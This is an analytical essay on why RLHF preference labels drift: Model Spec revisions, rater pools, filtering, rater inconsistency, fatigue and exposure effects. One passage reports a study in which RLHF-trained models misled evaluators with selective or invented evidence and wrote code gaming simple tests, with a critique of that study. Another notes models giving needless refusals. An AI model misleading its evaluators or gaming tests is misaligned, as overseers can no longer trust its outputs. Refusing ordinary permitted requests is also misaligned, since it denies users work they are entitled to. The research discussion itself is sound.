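In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI intended the draft as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, and it reflected documentation OpenAI already used internally. The public versions are therefore a partial record, with dates, of what OpenAI wanted its raters to prefer.

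OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly. An update in February 2025 put more weight on customization and on users' freedom to explore ideas, within limits meant to prevent real harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes two of its main parts: an order of precedence among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version dated 27 October 2025, lists "red-line principles", such as never letting the models help with severe harms like acts of violence. The general guidance on tone and disagreement could affect many ordinary comparisons, while the red lines would affect few.

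The 2024 draft of the Model Spec contained a principle against trying to change anyone's mind. In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI said it was especially interested in feedback on this principle. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* listed truthfulness and objectivity among the defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. In 2024, a rater had clear guidance to choose a reply that lets the matter drop over one that calmly restates the evidence. Following the newer emphasis, the same rater might reasonably choose the reply that restates the evidence.

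How closely raters follow the document is uncertain. The 2024 statement described an intention. The 2026 account describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, but it lists the readers as OpenAI's employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, and doesn't mention AI trainers. OpenAI also wrote there that the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models and that training may lag behind revisions. OpenAI doesn't explain in either account what happened to the pairs that raters had judged under an earlier version.

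One OpenAI result combines the effects of changed rules and changed models. OpenAI tested models of different ages against a single recent version of the document, and compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI warned that it expected some increase because the document had changed since it trained the older models. The March 2026 account calls this effect small but gives no figure, which OpenAI could have obtained by also testing GPT-4o against the 2024 draft.

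### Vendors, experts and filters

Even with fixed instructions, labels depend on who applies them. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out raters' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. A developer who replaced its whole pool with similar people, given the same screening and instructions, could therefore expect to lose about three percentage points of accuracy. The drop would be smaller if the developer replaced only part of the pool, and might be larger if it hired a different kind of person.

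Screening can change a pool in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%, and partly for their skill at recognizing and answering sensitive material. It hired a second group from the same vendors without screening. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened ones. If a project had stopped screening halfway through, agreement might have risen by nearly five points, and the people running it could easily have mistaken this for the effect of better instructions or clearer differences between responses.

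NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, used different rater pools for different tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed the general, science and coding comparisons, and the translation company Translated managed those in other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed work experience in software engineering. The pools also differed by location. About 57% of raters on the general comparisons were in the United States, compared with 25% on the coding comparisons, where 35% were in India or Egypt.

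Strength ratings from one vendor, Scale, clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from the other vendor, Translated, clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make firmer judgments, and that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier and so produced more similar responses. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their ratings followed the pattern of Scale's other comparisons, which makes the source of the prompts a weaker explanation. Code is a special case, though, because it often either works or fails.

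If the vendor was responsible, a developer that switched vendors would get a chart much like Meta's even if its models stayed the same.

Labels can change because facts change, even when raters' tastes and the developer's policy stay the same. In the rater guidelines it published with its data, NVIDIA told raters to judge facts as of the end of July 2024. For example, "three times" was the correct answer to how many times Spain had won the European football championship until 14 July 2024, when Spain won a fourth. After that, raters had to mark the answer as outdated and lower its score. Any developer who has old pairs judged again after a year or two will find some labels that have reversed for this reason. A fixed date in the guidelines prevents this, provided the raters keep to it.

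NVIDIA also expanded the guidelines from the previous dataset, HelpSteer2, to cover the new kinds of task. Raters of code had to consider whether a response had enough comments and followed established coding styles, and raters working in languages other than English had to mark down answers in the wrong language.

NVIDIA then changed the dataset again by filtering it. Three to five people rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. They removed the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, because they thought the task was too subjective or someone had missed something important. They acknowledge that this step is part of the reason the remaining ratings agree closely.

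A filter like this can hide a change in preferences. Suppose three people judge each pair of one long and one short answer, and everyone rates their favorite as "better", two points from the middle of the scale. If they disagree, their ratings are four points apart and the filter removes the pair. The table shows what the filter keeps as more raters come to prefer short answers.

| Raters who prefer the short answer | Pairs that survive the filter | Surviving labels that favor the long answer |
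|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 37% | 93% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

When the share of raters who dislike long answers rises from 10% to 30%, the labels in the finished dataset barely change. Most of the effect is on the number of discarded pairs, which developers seldom publish by batch.

### Developers' decisions or changed expectations

On one reading, none of this is preference change, because the developer decides what it wants from its model and the raters carry out that decision. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's shift of priorities this way, with OpenAI's own wishes unchanged even though the labels reversed. OpenAI cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness throughout, but put helpfulness first in training because doing otherwise would have required design decisions that it preferred to leave for later.

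In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might start refusing innocent ones, which would be undesirable for most uses. Two years later OpenAI's rules penalized needless refusals in detail, because by then its models were producing them. OpenAI seems to have objected to needless refusals from the start and written the rules when they appeared in its models.

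Alternatively, a developer may revise its rules partly because the public's expectations have changed, in which case the new labels reflect a real change in what people want. OpenAI's own account gives this reading some support. The company wrote in 2026 that it had changed the Model Spec substantially as it learned more about users' preferences and needs, and that many revisions came from public feedback. Mu and colleagues also named changes in user behavior as one reason safety guidelines evolve.

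But feedback on the first draft could have taught OpenAI more about what users wanted without those preferences having changed. Several of the other causes that OpenAI lists don't involve preferences. It added rules for autonomous agents and for spoken and visual interaction because it had new products, and it made other revisions because its safety policies had changed. It also gives an example of advice that better models made unnecessary. The document had told earlier models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, which current models learn to do without being told.

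Evidence for the second reading would have to come from people who never saw the rulebook. If a developer showed ordinary users the same pairs at two dates, without instructions, and their choices moved toward the new rules before the developer adopted them, the revision probably followed public opinion. The shift has to come first because users who have spent a year with a model built to the new rules may have learned to expect what it does. Feedback on a model that stayed in service unchanged would also help. If complaints about its long answers rose, the cause could not be a change in the answers, though it might be new users with different tastes.

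Researchers outside OpenAI could run part of this test using the dated versions of the Model Spec. They could take the passages that changed, write pairs of responses that would be ranked differently under the old and new wording, and ask people to choose without telling them about either version. If a large majority chose the responses favored under the new wording, that would show that OpenAI had moved towards what people want today. Only answers recorded in 2024 could show whether those people would have chosen differently then.

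## Studies that ask the same people again

A researcher can rule out new raters and new instructions as the cause of changed labels by having the same people judge the same material twice under the same rules. If a label still changes, the person either changed their mind or made a mistake one of the two times. The few studies of this kind found that people often contradict themselves, and the rate at which they do is the baseline for any count of changed labels.

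### Kidney allocation over five sessions

The largest of these studies concerns moral choices, not chat responses. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and expected gain in life. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

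Six comparisons came back twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients on different sides of the screen so that participants would not recognize the repeats. Participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. For someone who departs from it 6% of the time, the figure is about 11%.

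To tell a change of mind from noise, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, with a weight for each patient feature. They then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same choice on 10,000 random comparisons. Careless answers would make the models differ by about the same amount however far apart the sessions were. The models did diverge more as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers also split participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

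| Answers to repeated questions | Models fitted to each session | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the features they cared about most |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | The same, but began by weighing more features |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | Little change |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Kept weighing many features but changed their importance |

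The 55 people in the third row are the clearest case of noise, since their answers varied but the pattern behind them did not. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot show whether the first two groups were settling on a considered view or were tired and taking shortcuts. The last group is just as ambiguous. Its members answered faster than the third group, which suggests less deliberation, and the measure of their changing weights is a running total that can only go up.

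The researchers also trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. They drew most of the patients at random from the same ranges each time, so the comparisons did not become closer or harder as they do in RLHF batches. For the 153 people in the last group, the model's errors increased with time since training in three of four tests. A constant level of carelessness would not explain that increase.

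This is some of the best evidence that a model of human choices can go out of date because the people change, but it has two weaknesses. First, Keswani and colleagues chose these 153 people because their answers were unstable, and the increase was smaller for everyone else. Second, in one of the three tests, the model was trained on the fourth session, so its errors rose within the one remaining session, which lasted about 22 minutes. Fatigue could explain that rise as easily as a change of moral view.

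### Chat responses after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small, direct test on chat responses. The study examined whether people prefer answers that draw on personal information the chatbot has stored about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

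| First judgment | Chose the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants changed 32% of their choices, which matches the rate for the least stable kidney comparisons. Not all of these changes were reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer would count as a change.

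With 75 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%. The uncertainty is larger than that because only ten people supplied the answers. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it, although Keswani and colleagues found the same relation with difficulty in a far larger sample. The pairs were also unusual because a language model had selected the queries from each person where memory made a substantial difference. People's judgments of how much personal detail they want in an answer may depend more on mood than their judgments of whether an answer is correct.

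People can be steadier when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two chat responses were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. The repeats came within one sitting, which makes consistency easier, and the annotators did not have to say which response was better.

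### How much apparent drift inconsistency creates

Suppose a rater has a favorite in each pair and picks it with probability *q* each time. The rater then makes the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², the same formula as for two judges, so 68% agreement corresponds to a *q* of 80%. One label in five would go against the rater's favorite, and even a reward model that always predicted the favorite would match only 80% of the labels.

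The next table shows how this affects 1,000 invented pairs, each with one long and one short answer, that the same raters judge twice. At first, the raters lean towards the long answer in 600 pairs. In the last column, they switch to leaning towards the short answer in 100 of those 600 before the second judgment.

| | No change of preference | Preference changed on 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First labels favoring the long answer | 560 | 560 |
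| Second labels favoring the long answer | 560 | 500 |
| Labels that moved from long to short | 160 | 208 |
| Labels that moved from short to long | 160 | 148 |
| All changed labels | 320 | 356 |

In 1,000 repeated pairs, inconsistency alone changes 320 labels, and a real change in preference on one pair out of ten raises that only to 356. The direction of the changes is far more informative than their number. Inconsistency is as likely to move a label from long to short as the other way, so those changes cancel out on average, while the real change leaves a surplus of 60 towards the short answer. The standard error of that surplus is about 18, so 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect it.

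If raters are equally inconsistent in every batch, a reward model's accuracy is lower in all of them but does not decline from one to the next. Noise causes a decline only if raters become less consistent. In the example, if *q* fell from 80% to 70%, the labels favoring the long answer would fall from 560 to 540. Growing noise pushes any split towards 50–50 but cannot reverse it, so if the majority changes sides, that points to something other than noise.

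Raters could become less consistent when the responses they compare are closer in quality, even if the raters themselves haven't changed. Taken at face value, the agreement rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that people pick their own favorite about 85% of the time when they strongly prefer it and 71% when they slightly prefer it. If a fifth of a batch moved from strong to slight preferences, the best accuracy any reward model could reach would then fall by about three percentage points.

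### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Most preference datasets contain no repeated pairs, so some researchers look for people who judged nearly the same thing twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is. Both use 100-point scales, and the paper counts two scores from one person as conflicting if they differ by at least 15 points. Scores conflicted in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). But the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own pairs, which suggests that the people who supplied most of the pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

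A person can reasonably give different scores to prompts that are similar but not identical. Ghafouri and colleagues measured similarity by converting each text to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and checking how closely two lists point in the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms. Using a different embedding model, Qiu and colleagues found that such scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments of shared meaning (0.42) and hardly at all with their judgments of shared form. In one example, two responses had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

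The PluriHarms result rests on seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that one prompt deserved a higher harm score than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be a correct answer. The published counts also conflict, because the detailed breakdown includes more than 240 judgments from these four pairs alone that are at least 15 points apart. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of judgments differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These are better estimates of inconsistency, though they still include the effect of wording.

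PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which a person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report, and that in 14 the person had made up a view on the spot. They found only one case of a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the figure does not show how often exact repeats conflict. A changed score also does not necessarily mean a changed choice, because the greeting might have outscored the same alternative all three times.

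Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. A project that began recruiting a larger share of inconsistent annotators would therefore see its labels drift towards leniency, even if nobody changed their mind. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

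### Tired, strained and misled raters

Accuracy can fall within a single session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine people in a dataset of image labels whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although they had passed the attention checks. The researchers looked for people who had declined, so this doesn't establish how common such declines are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' own experiments use simulated human experts.

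Both tasks have right answers, so a decline is easy to see. With preference pairs, a developer would have to check whether each rater agrees with colleagues less often late in a session than early on. Every batch contains the beginnings and ends of sessions, so fatigue alone would not make later batches worse than earlier ones. It could if sessions or responses grew longer, as responses did in Meta's project. The radiologists' errors leaned towards false alarms, so tired raters' mistakes may not cancel out.

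Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under stress will increasingly favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This has not been measured, and testing it would require records that only developers hold. In their illustrative example, stressed raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive response, which raises its overall share by 3 points.

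Label noise can have a direction within a batch, because raters who share a vendor, a shift and a supervisor may make the same mistakes at the same time. If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give one label each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error on an even split would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, so shared noise could easily produce an apparent shift of several points in a single batch.

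A third cause is that responses can mislead raters who are judging as they did before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had 35 freelancers check answers about long passages and 10 students check computer programs, without telling them whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF. Each evaluator saw a question only once. The table gives the share of wrong judgments in the three experiments.

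| Task | Reward used in training | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Model of people's judgments on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions about a passage | Model of general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely increased how often the models' answers were correct, but it raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

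Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward model in the passage task never saw the passage, and that the chat model saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In those conditions, the chat model could improve its reward only by sounding convincing. Wen told them that the reward model's limited view followed an earlier study in which human judges also lacked the full text.

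Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment on general chat preferences with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF instead of staying near 50%. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation. Wen's study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it remains good evidence that the same evaluators make more mistakes when the outputs change in a certain way. This would be response shift, and having them judge old pairs again would not reveal it, because the mistakes occur only on the new responses.

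### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Bai and colleagues guessed that Anthropic's crowdworkers expected more after talking to better models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested a similar idea on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the models never changed, and the researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

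For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over all the votes studied. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Among votes by the same returning visitor, it rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise slowly with general experience.

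People became harder to satisfy but still ranked the two models in the same order. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). A change of more than about two points over that year's seven and a half months of data is unlikely. The share of ties also stayed the same.

RLHF labels are mostly choices between two responses, so this evidence counts against rising expectations as a major cause of drift in them. But absolute labels, such as whether a response is acceptable, would mean something different in 2024 than in 2023. The rise was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could remove most of it from one model's results by subtracting the trend in all the others, which reduced the monthly increase from 1.40 points to 0.19. This supports the idea behind anchor comparisons.

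The stable ranking does not rule out every change of taste. If visitors had come to dislike long answers, some strong models would have lost votes and others gained them, and the average could have stayed flat. The study is also limited because Chen and colleagues identified visitors by network address, so one identifier may cover several people. Visitors wrote their own prompts, which may have become harder in ways that the labels for difficulty and subject did not capture. Nobody paid the visitors or gave them guidelines.

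Meta's raters had no "both are bad" button. A rater who thought both answers were poor would probably have chosen "negligibly better / unsure", so rising standards could have added to those ratings. On the Arena, however, better models offset the rising standards, and the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Meta's models were also improving, so rising standards alone probably would not have caused the dramatic increase in "negligibly better / unsure" ratings that Meta described.

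### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Exposure can also change which style of response people like. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They controlled the warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

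In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen, so a general rise in standards cannot explain the result. The models did not change and assignment was random, so this is the clearest evidence here that a month of use can change people's preferences, in this case away from a style that is appealing at first.

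The difference in how helpful people found the warm and cold versions did not change over the month, so raters who judge helpfulness may be steadier than raters who judge likeability. Helpfulness ratings still fell over time among participants assigned to emotional conversations, relative to those who discussed politics.

Other recent experiments have also found that exposure affects people's judgments, but not always in the same direction. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that participants saw a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalized, which is the opposite of what happened on Chatbot Arena. People who keep using one assistant may learn how to get good answers from it, while Arena's visitors try many models and can compare an old one with the newest.

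In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), some participants used a model that the researchers had presented as stronger or weaker than it was. Whether the model met participants' expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but their performance on the tasks did not. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect could have been temporary, and they were not choosing between two AI responses.

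### Applying the results to paid raters

None of these studies followed professional raters through successive batches of preference pairs. Kirk's trial comes closest in duration, lasting about as long as Anthropic's online collection, but its participants spent only two or three hours in total with the chatbot. A full-time rater exceeds that on the first day. Paid raters might adapt much faster, or they might finish adapting so early that every batch after the first reflects the same preferences.

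By a rough calculation, the Arena effect could explain only a small part of Anthropic's decline. If the crowdworkers became pickier at the same rate as returning Arena visitors, 1.90 points a month, about 2% of pairs would have moved from a clear choice to "both are bad" over five weeks. Anthropic's workers had to choose anyway. If they guessed on all of these pairs, accuracy on them would fall from 74% to 50%. That would lower the overall figure by about half a point, compared with the actual difference of seven points between the base and online sets.

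Changes of taste are harder to bound. A drop in an engagement advantage from 11 points to 4 could reverse many choices between a warm answer and an otherwise equal cold one, but it would not affect pairs in which one answer is clearly more useful. Responses are more closely matched in late batches, so style decides more of the labels, and the same small change of taste would alter more labels there than in an early batch.

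Developers also influence their raters in ways that these experiments leave out. Written guidelines and regular feedback give raters a standard to return to, which should slow any drift that starts with the raters themselves. But they also teach raters to want what the developer wants. A rater who judges the same pair of responses differently after six months may have learned a new preference on the job, and may not apply it when using a chatbot at home.
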